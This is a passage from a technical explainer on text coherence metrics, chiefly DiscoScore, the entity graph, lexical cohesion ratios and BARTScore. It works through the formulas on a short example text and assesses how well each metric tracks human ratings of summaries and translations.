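
Reversing the order of a text's sentences doesn't change its score, provided the program links the same mentions in both versions. Every pair of sentences stays the same distance apart. Each edge now points the other way, but the formula adds up all the edges and divides by the number of sentences, so direction makes no difference. The entity grid doesn't have this problem, because reversing O– gives –O, a different transition with its own weight.

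The graph does much better on long articles than on the bridge text. Guinaudeau and Strube used 61 news documents with an average of 36 sentences and compared each with 20 shuffled copies. The version with roles and distance scored the original higher 88.9% of the time, against 87.7% for the entity grid and 91.5% for Elsner and Charniak's extension of it. A long article often mentions one thing for several sentences and then moves on, and shuffling spreads those mentions out. The bridge text, with four sentences, is too short to show much of that pattern. On the earthquake reports, which average about ten sentences, the graph's accuracy was only 63.5%.

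Telling a text from a random shuffle of its sentences is also an easy test. When the researchers removed a single sentence and used the graph to find its original place, the best version succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing.

Guinaudeau and Strube also tested the graph on 80 pairs of summaries in which people had rated one as clearly more coherent than the other. The best version of the graph agreed with the raters on 80.0% of the pairs, close to the 83.3% that Barzilay and Lapata had reported for the grid. But that version ignores distance, so it would give every reordering of a summary the same score. Adding distance lowered the agreement to 65.0%. Guinaudeau and Strube noted that the more coherent summaries tended to have more and shorter sentences. More sentences allow a higher score, because the version without distance gives (*N* − 1)/2 to a summary of *N* sentences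 in which every sentence shares a noun with every other. Some of the 80.0% agreement may therefore be due to the number of sentences.

### Related words, chains and ratios

Matching identical nouns misses the connection between "bridge" and "crossing". The lexical graph, which Mesgar and Strube proposed in 2016, links sentences through semantic entities, which Zhao and colleagues describe as sets of lexically related words. It is hard to decide how closely related the words in a set must be. If "bridge" and "beam" were grouped together because a beam is part of a bridge, all four sentences would mention that group, every pair would have an edge, and the entity-graph formula would give 1.08 for any order of the sentences. Looser matching finds more real connections, but it can also remove the little information the graph had about sentence order.

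Wong and Kit (2012), in *Extending Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics with Lexical Cohesion To Document Level*, drop the graph and count words. Their two ratios are

$$RC = \frac{\text{repeated content words}}{\text{content words}} \qquad LC = \frac{\text{lexical cohesion devices}}{\text{content words}}$$

Content words are the words left after removing ones such as "the" and "in". RC counts the content words that occur more than once, treating different forms of the same stem as repeats. LC also counts synonyms and other related words, such as "bicycle" and "vehicle", using WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Both ratios can be computed without a reference.

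The bridge text has 16 content words. "Bridge" and "beam" each occur twice, so RC is 4/16, or 0.25. The scramble has the same words and therefore the same RC. The incoherent passage that ends with weddings has 14 content words, six of them repeated, so its RC is higher, at 0.43.

Wong and Kit still had good reason to try these ratios, because human translations in two collections of translated news contained 9% to 11% more lexical cohesion devices than machine translations. They compared the ratios with human ratings of six systems that had translated 100 Chinese documents. At the system level, the Pearson correlation was 0.87 for RC and 0.82 for LC, about the same as for BLEU. With only six systems, these figures are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for LC runs from 0.02 to 0.98. For individual documents, the correlation was 0.24 for RC and 0.27 for LC, against 0.45 for BLEU.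 A weighted average of BLEU and LC reached 0.47.

The raters in that study judged the adequacy of the translation sentence by sentence, not its coherence. The result suggests that better translation systems repeat words more, which is weaker evidence than a correlation with coherence would be. Wong and Kit warn that too much repetition can make a text worse.

Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2015), in *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation with Gist Consistency and Text Cohesion*, object that RC and LC reward repetition in machine translations even when it is an error. In one of their datasets, the machine translations had more repeated words than the human ones. They instead compare the translation's lexical chains with those of a reference. A lexical chain is usually a series of related words that runs through a text, but Gong and colleagues simplify it to a list of the sentences in which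 one word occurs. If a chain in the reference has *m* entries and the candidate's chain for the same word shares *m*′ of them, the match is *m*′/*m*. The score is the sum of the matches divided by the number of chains in the candidate, so a chain with no counterpart in the reference lowers it.

With the original bridge text as the reference, the chains are {1, 4} for "bridge" and {2, 3} for "beam". The scramble has {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Each chain matches the reference in one of its two entries, so the scramble scores 0.5, while the original scores 1. This ranking is right, but the scores depend on the sentences of the two texts lining up. If the original gained a harmless opening sentence, its chains would become {2, 5} and {3, 4}, and its score would drop to 0.25, below the scramble. Translations usually follow the source sentence by sentence, so the method suits them better than summaries.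 On the dataset that Wong and Kit had used, adding the chain score to BLEU raised its Kendall correlation with document adequacy ratings from 0.43 to 0.48. The gain for METEOR, which also matches synonyms, was less than 0.01.

### Comparing rhetorical trees

Repeated words show that two statements concern the same thing, but not how they are related. To capture those relations, Guzmán, Joty and colleagues (2014) used rhetorical structure theory in *Using Discourse Structure Improves Machine Translation Evaluation*. A parser builds one rhetorical tree for the candidate translation of a sentence and another for the reference, and the metric counts the subtrees they share. *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Joty, Guzmán and colleagues, 2017) describes the method at length.

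Suppose the reference is "The town closed the bridge because engineers had found cracks." In its discourse tree, the closure is the nucleus and the cause is a satellite. If a system writes "The town closed the bridge and engineers had found cracks," only one word has changed, but the tree now joins two statements of equal rank. One version of the metric, DR, compares only the trees and would detect this difference. Another, DR-LEX, also includes the words, and gives partial credit when two trees have the same shape but different labels.

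Joty and colleagues tested DR and DR-LEX on translations into English from a 2012 competition in which people had ranked the output of different systems. DR-LEX had an average system-level correlation of 0.88 with those rankings, and DR had 0.81, about the same as BLEU. Averaging each of 15 existing metrics with DR raised their mean correlation from 0.82 to 0.85, and averaging them with DR-LEX raised it to 0.87. On single sentences, DR alone did very poorly, with a Kendall's tau of -0.43, partly because it produced many ties, which the competition's formula penalised heavily. A combination of 18 existing metrics and five rhetorical ones came first in the 2014 competition.

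Most of DR-LEX's performance comes from the words. Without any tree, its system-level correlation over three years of data was 0.849. Adding the bare shape of the tree raised that to 0.859, the distinction between nucleus and satellite to 0.879, and the names of the relations to 0.881. Joty and colleagues suspect that the names add so little because the parser often gets them wrong on machine translations.

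Each of these trees also covers only one sentence. The reference sentences in the competition data averaged 2.8 units, which is enough to compare, but each sentence of the bridge text is a single clause with no internal structure. The method measures whether a translation preserves the logic within a sentence, but it cannot detect that the sentences are in the wrong order.

### Repeated mentions and reliable tools

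The grid, the graph and the ratios all depend on a text mentioning things more than once in a recognisable way. The coherent rewording of the bridge text, which uses words like "crossing" and "girder", repeats no noun. Its entity-graph score and its RC are therefore both 0, and it scores lower than the scramble, as it did with BLEU. Short texts are especially likely to have this problem because they have little room to mention an entity again.

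Coreference resolution should help, but the programs that do it are designed for well-ordered text. Barzilay and Lapata note that the programs' accuracy is close to random on shuffled sentences. They therefore resolved the references in the original article and copied the links to the shuffled versions, which is impossible when the only text available is the one that may be incoherent. Guinaudeau and Strube resolved coreference using only clues that don't depend on order, but this still lowered the graph's best agreement with the summary raters from 80.0% to 70.0%. Feng and Hirst (2012) found coreference resolution crucial for the earthquake reports, but in another comparison it reduced the grid's accuracy from 80.8% to 78.8%.

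Parsers have a similar weakness. In the 2014 competition, Joty and colleagues' combined metric beat its best rival on four of five language pairs. The exception was Hindi to English, where the translations were so poor that the parser struggled to analyse them. News summaries pose a different problem. *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (Steen and Markert, 2022) concludes that SummEval, a set of news summaries, is "not conducive to entity-based modelling", although the approach has worked on many other coherence tasks.

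## How does DiscoScore compute its scores?

Zhao and colleagues designed DiscoScore to both track the nouns that a text keeps mentioning and compare the text's BERT vectors with those of a reference. The metric has two variants. DS-Focus compares how often, and in what contexts, the candidate and reference mention the nouns they share. DS-Sent links sentences that have a noun in common, as the entity graph does, uses the links to build one vector for each whole text, and measures how similar the two vectors are.

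Both variants use centering theory's idea that coherence depends on what a text keeps in the reader's attention. They leave out the theory's ranking of subjects above objects, its three transitions, and its pronoun rule.

### Choosing the foci

A focus is an entity or noun that holds the reader's attention in a stretch of text. DiscoScore can find foci in two ways, and either works with both variants.

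With the noun option, each distinct noun is a focus. The bridge text has eight foci, the same nouns that head the columns of its entity grid. "Bridge" and "beam" have two mentions each, and the other six have one each.

With the semantic entity option, the program groups related nouns into a single focus. It looks up a vector for each noun and puts two nouns in the same group if the similarity of their vectors is above a threshold. Unlike BERT's vectors, these don't depend on context. The released code uses vectors based on grammatical relations, which tend to put a word close to others that could replace it in a sentence. "Bridge" should therefore be closer to "tunnel" than to "beam". The sentences of the bridge text are then less likely to all have the same focus, but in an article about a bridge and a tunnel, the program could treat the two as one focus.

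### DS-Focus

DS-Focus has four steps.

1. A BERT-type model, the encoder, turns every token of both texts into a vector that depends on its context.
2. For each focus, the program adds up the vectors of all the tokens that mention it. It does this separately for each text.
3. For each focus that occurs in both texts, it measures the distance between the two totals.
4. It adds up these distances and divides by the number of foci in the candidate.

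For a reference *x* and a candidate *y*, the total for focus *f* in the reference is

$$v_f(x) = \sum_{t \in T_f(x)} e_t$$

where *T*<sub>f</sub>(*x*) is the set of tokens in *x* that mention *f*, and *e*<sub>t</sub> is the vector of token *t*. The total for the candidate, *v*<sub>f</sub>(*y*), works the same way. The score is

$$\text{DS-Focus}(y, x) = \frac{1}{N_y} \sum_{f \in \Phi} \lVert v_f(y) - v_f(x) \rVert$$

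where Φ is the set of foci that occur in both texts, *N*<sub>y</sub> is the number of foci in the candidate, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A score of 0 means that all the shared foci have identical totals. There is no upper limit, and lower is better.

Suppose a reference has two foci, the bridge and the beam, and mentions each twice. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but let every mention of the bridge have the vector (1, 0) and every mention of the beam (0, 1). The reference's totals are then (2, 0) for the bridge and (0, 2) for the beam. A candidate that mentions the bridge three times and the beam twice has totals of (3, 0) and (0, 2). The distances between the candidate's totals and the reference's are 1 for the bridge and 0 for the beam, so the score is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5.

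The extra mention affects the score because the program adds the vectors. If it averaged them, the bridge would have the vector (1, 0) in both texts and the repetition would not affect the score.

Here are some other candidates for the same reference:

| Candidate | Sum of distances | Foci in candidate | DS-Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge twice, beam twice | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bridge three times, beam twice | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
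| Bridge once, beam twice | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Bridge three times, beam twice, two new nouns | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Bridge twice, beam never | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula penalizes one mention too many as much as one too few. The results in the last two rows are less reasonable. Adding two nouns that the reference doesn't contain halves the distance, because it increases only the number the program divides by. Leaving out the beam altogether brings no penalty, because the formula compares only foci that appear in both texts.

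Repetition does occur in practice. Lin, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, used both variants of DiscoScore to evaluate machine-written abstracts of biomedical articles. In one experiment, they gave the language model five important medical terms for each part of the article it summarised. Average DS-Focus rose from 0.828 to 0.931 with a short prompt, and from 0.885 to 0.933 with a more detailed one. They suggest that the model gave the supplied terms too much weight. If it mentioned them too often, that would raise DS-Focus.

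### How sentence order affects DS-Focus

DS-Focus adds up token vectors, and their order doesn't change the total. Sentence order can therefore affect the score only through the context that shapes each vector, as with BERTScore and MoverScore. If every token kept its vector when the sentences moved, the scrambled bridge text would have a DS-Focus of 0 against the original, which is the best possible score.

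How much this matters depends on the encoder. If a focus has *m* mentions and none of their vectors moves by more than δ, its total moves by at most *m*δ. Suppose all the noun vectors in the bridge text have length 1 and scrambling moves each of them by 0.1. Suppose also that the two mentions of the bridge move in the same direction, as do the two mentions of the beam. The six nouns mentioned once then contribute 0.1 each, and the two mentioned twice contribute 0.2 each. The sum is 1.0, and dividing it by the eight foci gives a DS-Focus of 0.125.

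If the sentences stay in their original order but (c) becomes "They replaced the beam of the bridge over the summer," the extra mention of the bridge adds a distance of 1, assuming the other vectors stay the same. DS-Focus is then 1/8, which is also 0.125. With these invented numbers, DS-Focus penalizes adding a harmless phrase as much as scrambling the whole text.

The coherent rewording of the bridge text ("In March the council shut the ageing crossing…") shares only the nouns "March", "cracks", "summer" and "October" with the original. Each occurs once in both texts, so the score depends only on how far the new context moves the vectors of those four nouns. Nouns with no counterpart in the original, such as "crossing" and "girder", don't affect the score. The rewording therefore scores well, unlike on BLEU or the entity graph, but only because the metric ignores most of its nouns.

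Better matching would make the rewording's score worse. With the semantic entity option, the program might match "crossing" to the bridge and "girder" to the beam. The original mentions each of them twice and the rewording only once, so each match would add a distance of about 1. The rewording has ten nouns, so its DS-Focus would rise by about 0.2.

### DS-Sent

DS-Sent keeps track of which sentences the shared nouns connect. It first puts the links of the entity graph into a table, the matrix *A*, for each text separately. If *i* and *j* are the positions of two sentences, with *i* before *j*, then

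$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-i} & \text{if the two sentences share a focus} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All other entries are 0, including those where *j* comes before *i*. A second version replaces the 1 in the fraction with the number of foci the two sentences share. Both versions give the same weights for the bridge text, where linked sentences share only one noun. They differ on the example that comes with the released code, whose reference is a short football report. Its last two sentences both mention Townsend, England and an equaliser, so the link between them has a weight of 1 in the first version and 3 in the second.

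The next step combines the links with the content of the sentences. The encoder gives one vector per sentence, and these vectors are the rows of a matrix *S*. The program computes

$$H = (A + I)\,S$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of *H* is a sentence's own vector plus the vectors of the later sentences it links to, multiplied by the weights of the links. Adding *I* is what keeps the sentence's own vector. Without it, the first sentence of a text would disappear from the result, because no earlier sentence links to it.

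Two texts can have different numbers of sentences, so the program reduces *H* to a vector of fixed length. It takes the mean, maximum, minimum and sum of each column of *H* and joins the four results into one long vector, *g*. The score is the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors:

$$\text{DS-Sent}(y, x) = \cos\big(g(y),\ g(x)\big)$$

A higher score is better, and a candidate identical to the reference scores 1.

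### DS-Sent on the bridge text

To calculate this by hand, we can assume that the four sentences have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that each sentence keeps its vector when the order changes. The vector for (a) is then (1, 0, 0, 0), the vector for (b) is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The original text is the reference and the scrambled version is the candidate.

In the original, (b) and (c) share "beam" at distance 1, and (a) and (d) share "bridge" at distance 3. With the sentences in the order a, b, c, d,

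$$A + I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac{1}{3} \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of *H* are therefore *a* + *d*/3, *b* + *c*, *c* and *d*. In the scramble (*a*, *d*, *c*, *b*), both pairs are adjacent and *c* now comes before *b*, so the rows are *a* + *d*, *d*, *c* + *b* and *b*.

Taking the mean, maximum, minimum and sum of each column gives the following, with the numbers in the order a, b, c, d for both texts:

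| | Original | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25, 0.50 |
| Maximum | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Minimum | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum | 1, 1, 2, 1.33 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

To get the cosine, we multiply the matching numbers and add up the products. The means contribute 0.48, the maxima 4, the minima 0 and the sums 7.67, a total of 12.15. The two long vectors have lengths of 3.50 and 3.82, so

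$$\text{DS-Sent} = \frac{12.15}{3.50 \times 3.82} \approx 0.91$$

The row of sums shows how reordering the same four sentences affects the score by changing their weights. Each sentence counts once, plus the weights of its links to earlier sentences. In the original, (c) counts twice because it mentions the beam again after (b), while in the scramble (b) counts twice because it comes after (c).

The same calculation for some other candidates, with the original as the reference throughout, gives these scores:

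| Candidate | DS-Sent |
|---|---|
| Original (a, b, c, d) | 1.00 |
| Beam sentences first (b, c, a, d) | 0.99 |
| Coherent rewording, with ideal sentence vectors | 0.95 |
| Original with a harmless opening sentence | 0.92 |
| Scrambled (a, d, c, b) | 0.91 |
| Reversed (d, c, b, a) | 0.90 |

Some of these results improve on earlier metrics. The entity graph gives a text and its reversal the same score, but DS-Sent distinguishes them because only the earlier sentence in a pair incorporates the content of the later one. DS-Sent can also rank the rewording above the scramble. The figure of 0.95 assumes a perfect encoder, which represents the first sentence of the rewording as the combined content of (a) and (b), and the second as that of (c) and (d). A real encoder won't match the different wording so exactly, so the score will be lower.

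Other results are less encouraging. The order b, c, a, d scores 0.99, even though it opens with "Engineers had found cracks in its main beam" before mentioning a bridge and puts the closure after the repair. It gets this score because (c) still follows (b), (d) still follows (a), and the only change is that (a) and (d) are now adjacent. Adding an opening such as "Drivers in the valley rely on one route", which shares no noun with the rest, does no harm to the original, but it lowers the score almost as much as the scramble does. It leaves the links between the other sentences intact, however, and the original still scores above the scramble, unlike with lexical chains.

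Unrelated sentence vectors also exaggerate the effect of order. Sentences about the same bridge should have fairly similar vectors, and the more similar they are, the less it matters which one counts twice. If all four sentences had the same vector, the scramble would score 0.999. With a real encoder, it would probably score between 0.91 and 0.999. DS-Sent scores for real systems also tend to be close together. On the two datasets that Lin and colleagues used, the averages for very different systems all lay between 0.81 and 0.93.

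### The encoders and their limits

The two variants use different encoders, which Zhao and colleagues chose because they worked best in initial trials. DS-Focus uses Conpono, which is the same size as the basic version of BERT. In *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models*, Iter, Guu and colleagues (2020) trained it to predict which text comes a given number of sentences away from a starting sentence. With (a) as the starting sentence and a distance of two, the model would have to choose (c) over its neighbours and over random sentences from other documents. On DiscoEval, a set of seven tests of how well a model represents discourse, Conpono beat the previous best results by an average of four percentage points.

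Conpono has to learn something about sentence order to do well in this training. That is a reason to expect its noun vectors to change more than plain BERT's when the order changes, and DS-Focus depends on such changes. But the training concerns whole sentences, not individual nouns, so it doesn't guarantee a large change.

DS-Sent uses BERT-NLI, a version of BERT with extra training on natural language inference. In that task, a model predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. This training suits DS-Sent, which needs vectors that capture what a whole sentence means.

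The usage example in the released code's documentation loads plain BERT and then calls both variants. Anyone who copies it should check which encoder is running and report it with the scores.

BERT-type encoders like these accept at most 512 tokens at a time, which is usually fewer than 400 English words. A user has to cut a longer text or encode it in parts. Cutting the text removes every mention of a focus after the cut from the DS-Focus totals. Encoding it in parts produces vectors that don't reflect context from the other parts. The biomedical articles in the main dataset of Lin and colleagues have a median length of 2,959 tokens, so DiscoScore can compare the abstracts but not typical whole articles.

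Both variants also need a reference, and they score a text by its similarity to that reference whether or not the reference is coherent. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so if the scramble were the reference, the original would score 0.91 and the scramble 1. This matters for a dataset like SummEval, where experts rated the references poorly for coherence.

### Zeros and the direction of the score

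If the candidate and the reference share no focus, DS-Focus has no distances to add up and gives 0, the same score as a perfect match. A summary of the wrong article could get this score, and so could a good paraphrase that uses different nouns throughout. Averaging these zeros with the other scores makes a system look better than it is, so it is safer to count these cases separately.

DS-Sent doesn't have this problem, because it looks for shared foci only within each text. If neither text repeats a noun, *A* contains only zeros and *H* equals *S*. The metric then compares the general content of the two texts, and sentence order has no effect unless it changes the sentence vectors. By the formula, two texts with similar content would still score high, but according to the documentation, the package's discourse metrics return 0 when the texts contain "no word repetition" or similar signs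 of coherence. A DS-Sent score of 0 from the software may therefore mean only that there were no links to measure. For DS-Focus, a 0 can mean either that or a perfect match.

DS-Sent measures similarity, so higher is better, while DS-Focus measures distance, so lower is better unless the code reverses the sign, as some software does. The documentation doesn't say whether this code does, but the results of Lin and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. Their DS-Focus scores are all positive, and they treat lower scores as better, which fits the formula.

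Their scores also show that DS-Focus has no fixed scale. The same system, with the same prompt, averaged 0.828 on their main dataset and 2.116 on another set of biomedical articles. Nor do the variants always agree on which system is better:

| System | DS-Focus (lower is better) | DS-Sent (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LED, trained on PubMed articles | 0.670 | 0.908 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.596 | 0.866 |

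LED is an older summarisation model, and Qwen 2.5 is a general-purpose language model that wrote its abstracts in several steps. Qwen scores better on DS-Focus, but LED scores better on DS-Sent. Lin and colleagues collected no human ratings, so we can't tell from their study which variant is right.

A user can check the sign of DS-Focus by scoring a text against itself, which should give 0, and then scoring a copy with one extra occurrence of a noun against the original. If the second score is positive, the code returns a distance, and the user needs to reverse the sign before comparing the scores with human ratings. Otherwise a Kendall's tau of 0.6 would appear as -0.6.

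## How closely does DiscoScore follow human ratings?

Zhao and colleagues compared 16 metrics, including DiscoScore, on summaries and translated documents. They report that DiscoScore ranks systems much as people do, and that its correlation with human ratings is on average more than 0.10 higher than that of BARTScore, then a leading metric. DiscoScore correlates far less with human ratings of individual texts, and its lead over BARTScore depends on how each metric is set up.

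### Ranking summarisation systems

The main test uses SummEval's expert ratings for 12 abstractive systems, which write their own sentences rather than copying them from the article. SummEval has 11 reference summaries per article, the original and ten that other people wrote. A reference-based metric therefore gives each summary 11 scores, and the main results use their mean. Averaging these means over the articles gives one score per system.

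Twelve systems make 66 pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs each metric puts in the same order as the experts' coherence ratings do, assuming no ties.

| Metric | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the experts' order |
|---|---|---|
| DS-Focus, with nouns | 0.758 | 58 |
| BARTScore | 0.606 | 53 |
| LC | 0.515 | 50 |
| BERTScore | 0.303 | 43 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.091 | 36 |

Guessing would get about 33 pairs right, so ROUGE-1 is almost useless here. LC, a ratio from Wong and Kit (2012), needs no neural network, yet it gets seven more pairs right than BERTScore.

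DS-Focus leads BARTScore by only five pairs. Using each summary's highest BARTScore across the references, instead of the mean, raises BARTScore's tau to 0.788, or 59 pairs, and puts it ahead of DS-Focus. There is a good argument for using the maximum, because people can summarise an article in several ways and a good summary only has to resemble one of them.

DS-Focus agrees slightly better with the ratings for relevance (0.818, or 60 pairs) and fluency (0.788, or 59 pairs) than with those for coherence. A difference of one or two pairs means little, but these results provide no evidence that the metric responds to coherence in particular. The formula gives no reason to expect that either, because it compares how two texts use the same nouns, which depends on their content as well as their organisation.

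The choice of systems also makes it harder to tell whether DiscoScore distinguishes coherence from factual consistency. The test leaves out systems like NEUSUM and BanditSum, which do well on factual consistency but badly on coherence, so it has fewer cases where the two qualities differ.

### How BARTScore works

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, treat evaluation as a prediction problem: a good text is one that a language model would be likely to write. Their model, BART, reads one text and generates another, token by token. If BART reads text *x*, the score of text *y*, which has *m* tokens, is

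$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ x)$$

Here *p* is the probability that BART assigns to token *t* after reading *x* and the earlier tokens of *y*. Every token has the same weight ω. With weights of 1/*m*, the score is the average log-probability. Suppose a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are -0.69, -2.30 and -0.22, so the score is -1.07. If the second token had a probability of 0.4, the score would be -0.61, which is better because it is closer to 0.

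Each probability depends on the preceding text, so sentence order can affect the score directly. When "They replaced the beam" comes before any mention of the engineers, BART tends to assign "They" a lower probability. Steen and Markert point out that BART's original training also included putting shuffled sentences back in order.

The metric has four versions, which differ in what BART reads and what it predicts:

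- Faithfulness: it reads the source article and predicts the candidate.
- Precision: it reads the reference and predicts the candidate.
- Recall: it reads the candidate and predicts the reference.
- F-score: the average of precision and recall.

Yuan and colleagues use the faithfulness version of BARTScore to measure coherence, but the DiscoScore comparison used the F-score version. Half of the F-score is recall, the probability of the reference given the candidate, and the reference's sentences stay in the same order however badly the candidate is organised. The recall version was one of the metrics that failed to detect swapped sentences in stress tests by He and colleagues.

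BARTScore's faithfulness version does better. Its system-level tau for coherence on SummEval was 0.72 in Steen and Markert's tests and 0.735 in *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022). *MENLI* reports 0.676 for DiscoScore on the same ratings. BARTScore therefore seems to rank systems at least as well as DiscoScore when people use it as its designers intended, and it doesn't need a reference. It may have an unfair advantage on SummEval, though. The version that Steen and Markert tested had extra training on CNN/DailyMail, the source of SummEval's articles, and it strongly favoured summaries by BART itself.

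### Scoring individual summaries

At the text level, Zhao and colleagues found much lower correlations on SummEval. Averaged over the four rated qualities, Kendall's tau was 0.157 for DS-Sent, 0.141 for BARTScore and 0.108 for DS-Focus, even though DS-Focus was the best of the three at ranking systems for coherence. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.108 means 55% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.157 means 58%.

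The two results are compatible, because averaging over 100 articles removes much of the random error in a metric's scores.

Text-level agreement can be better than this. Yuan and colleagues report a Spearman correlation (another rank correlation) of 0.448 with SummEval's coherence ratings for the faithfulness version after extra training on news summaries, and an average of 0.39 over the four qualities. Spearman correlations are usually higher than Kendall's tau, and the two studies used different sets of systems, but those differences alone probably don't explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.14.

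Zhao and colleagues put more weight on the system-level results because researchers typically compare whole systems. That is reasonable for comparing summarisers on a test set with references, but not for scoring single texts.

DiscoScore needs a reference text, which is rarely available when choosing between drafts or holding back an incoherent answer, so it would be unsuitable for these uses even if its text-level correlation were perfect. Steen and Markert left reference-based metrics out of their main comparison because such metrics are less flexible, especially for choosing between drafts. A developer looking for failures in a test set does have references, but a metric that orders 55% of pairs correctly is a poor guide to which summaries to read.

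The system-level figures also overstate how useful the metric is for comparing systems. People usually compare systems of similar quality, while SummEval's differ a lot. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) calculated correlations with human ratings using only pairs of systems whose automatic scores were close, as they often are in practice. Its best estimate of ROUGE's correlation was near 0. DS-Focus may do better, but its 58 correct pairs probably include many easy ones.

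The same study recommends averaging a metric over the full test set, including summaries without human ratings, because this makes the system-level correlation more precise. DiscoScore's users could do this with little extra effort, since it requires no new human ratings.

The estimates are imprecise because 12 systems are very few. Steen and Markert calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.89 for the faithfulness version of BARTScore with 17 systems, and the interval for DS-Focus with 12 is unlikely to be much narrower. A lead of five pairs out of 66 is weak evidence that DS-Focus is better, although two metrics with overlapping intervals can still differ reliably when they score the same summaries.

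### Focus frequency and repetition

DiscoScore has two variants: DS-Focus, which uses focus frequency, and DS-Sent, which uses sentence links. To explain why one works better than the other, Zhao and colleagues measured each feature's discriminativeness, which is how well it separates generated texts from human references. If generated summaries differ from references more in focus frequency than in sentence links, a metric based on focus frequency can distinguish them more easily.

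This helps to explain the correlations, but a feature can separate human from generated text for reasons other than coherence, and repetition is probably one of them. For example, in the SummEval summary with the phrase "camera camera camera", each extra "camera" could raise DS-Focus.

A system that gets stuck repeating words like this probably has other faults too, so raters will give it low scores for several qualities. DS-Focus could therefore rank the systems well by detecting repetition, without measuring whether their sentences connect. This would also fit its high correlations with fluency and relevance. One could test this by deleting the accidental repetitions from the summaries and collecting new ratings. If the correlation with coherence fell sharply, the metric would be less useful for current language models, which rarely repeat words this way.

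A difference from the references is not necessarily a fault, because the experts rated SummEval's original references poorly for coherence. The ten additional references may be better organised, which would make the mean over all 11 a safer standard than the original alone.

An ablation gives more direct evidence of what one part of a metric contributes. Researchers remove or replace that part and test the metric again. Without its sentence graph, DS-Sent would compare only the sentence vectors. The scrambled bridge text would score 1 instead of 0.91, as would any other order of the same sentences, provided the vectors stayed the same. If the graph improves the correlation with human ratings, the links must carry information that the sentence vectors lack.

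SummEval leaves limited room for such an improvement. Steen and Markert found that in 18% of its summaries no two sentences share an entity, and that on average 30% of the sentences in a summary have no such link. Their program looked for matching words, so DiscoScore's noun matching may give somewhat different figures. But when a summary and its references have no links, DS-Sent gives the same score with or without the graph.

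Zhao and colleagues chose the encoders Conpono and BERT-NLI after initial trials. If those trials used the same ratings as the final tests, the reported correlations are a little too high, though the effect may be small. Chen and Eger had a similar problem with the settings of their own metrics. When they repeated the evaluation on each dataset with settings chosen on the others, performance on reference-based summary evaluation fell by an average of 3.6%.

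### Newsroom and translation

Newsroom has ratings for only seven systems, or 21 pairs. Zhao and colleagues found that its candidates and references share few foci. This is a serious problem for DS-Focus but not for DS-Sent, which doesn't need the two texts to share nouns.

A high correlation on Newsroom is also less impressive than it looks because, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, its seven systems are easy to tell apart. Even when systems differ clearly, though, the choice of metric can matter a lot. In Yuan and colleagues' text-level results for coherence, BARTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.679 when it used the source article, while BERTScore had 0.147 and ROUGE-1 had 0.095.

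The translation test covers whole documents translated from Chinese to English. Its ratings follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which people mark individual errors such as omissions, wrong pronouns and misspellings.

| Correlation with MQM ratings | DS-Sent | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| Individual documents | 0.200 | 0.349 |

DS-Sent is much better than BARTScore at ranking the systems, but much worse on individual documents. This test is weaker evidence about coherence than the SummEval test, because MQM covers many kinds of translation error. Some, such as a wrong pronoun, can make a document hard to follow, but others, such as a mistranslated noun, may leave its organisation intact.

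Zhao and colleagues released scripts for repeating the SummEval and Newsroom experiments. Their documentation lists the code for the translation experiment as forthcoming, so other researchers would have to rebuild that experiment themselves.

### Later tests

Fully independent tests of DiscoScore against human coherence ratings are hard to find. The 2026 study by Lin and colleagues has no human ratings. The study by Chen and Eger does compare DiscoScore with such ratings, although Steffen Eger is also one of DiscoScore's designers. It uses the focus-frequency variant and reports these system-level correlations with coherence on SummEval:

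| Metric | Mean over references | Maximum over references |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoScore | 0.676 | 0.279 |
| BERTScore | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| BARTScore, F-score | 0.515 | 0.647 |
| ROUGE | 0.191 | 0.176 |

The values fit a ranking of all 17 entries in SummEval, or 136 pairs. DiscoScore again comes first when the scores are means, which gives some support to the original result, but it leads BERTScore by only four pairs (114 to 110).

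BERTScore's tau of 0.618 is twice the figure in the DiscoScore paper and almost three times the 0.21 that Fabbri and colleagues reported. Chen and Eger ran BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, and the studies also rank different systems. Changing a metric's setup can evidently affect its correlation more than switching to another metric. This weakens the conclusion that BERT-based metrics measure coherence less well than the older discourse metrics. With RoBERTa-large, BERTScore reaches a higher tau than LC did in the original comparison, though on a different set of systems.

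DiscoScore may have fallen to 0.279 with the maximum because DS-Focus is a distance, so a program that takes the maximum before reversing the sign will pick the reference that fits the summary worst. But taking the maximum also raised DiscoScore's correlation with factual consistency from 0.279 to 0.676. Anyone who uses several references should report how they combined the scores.

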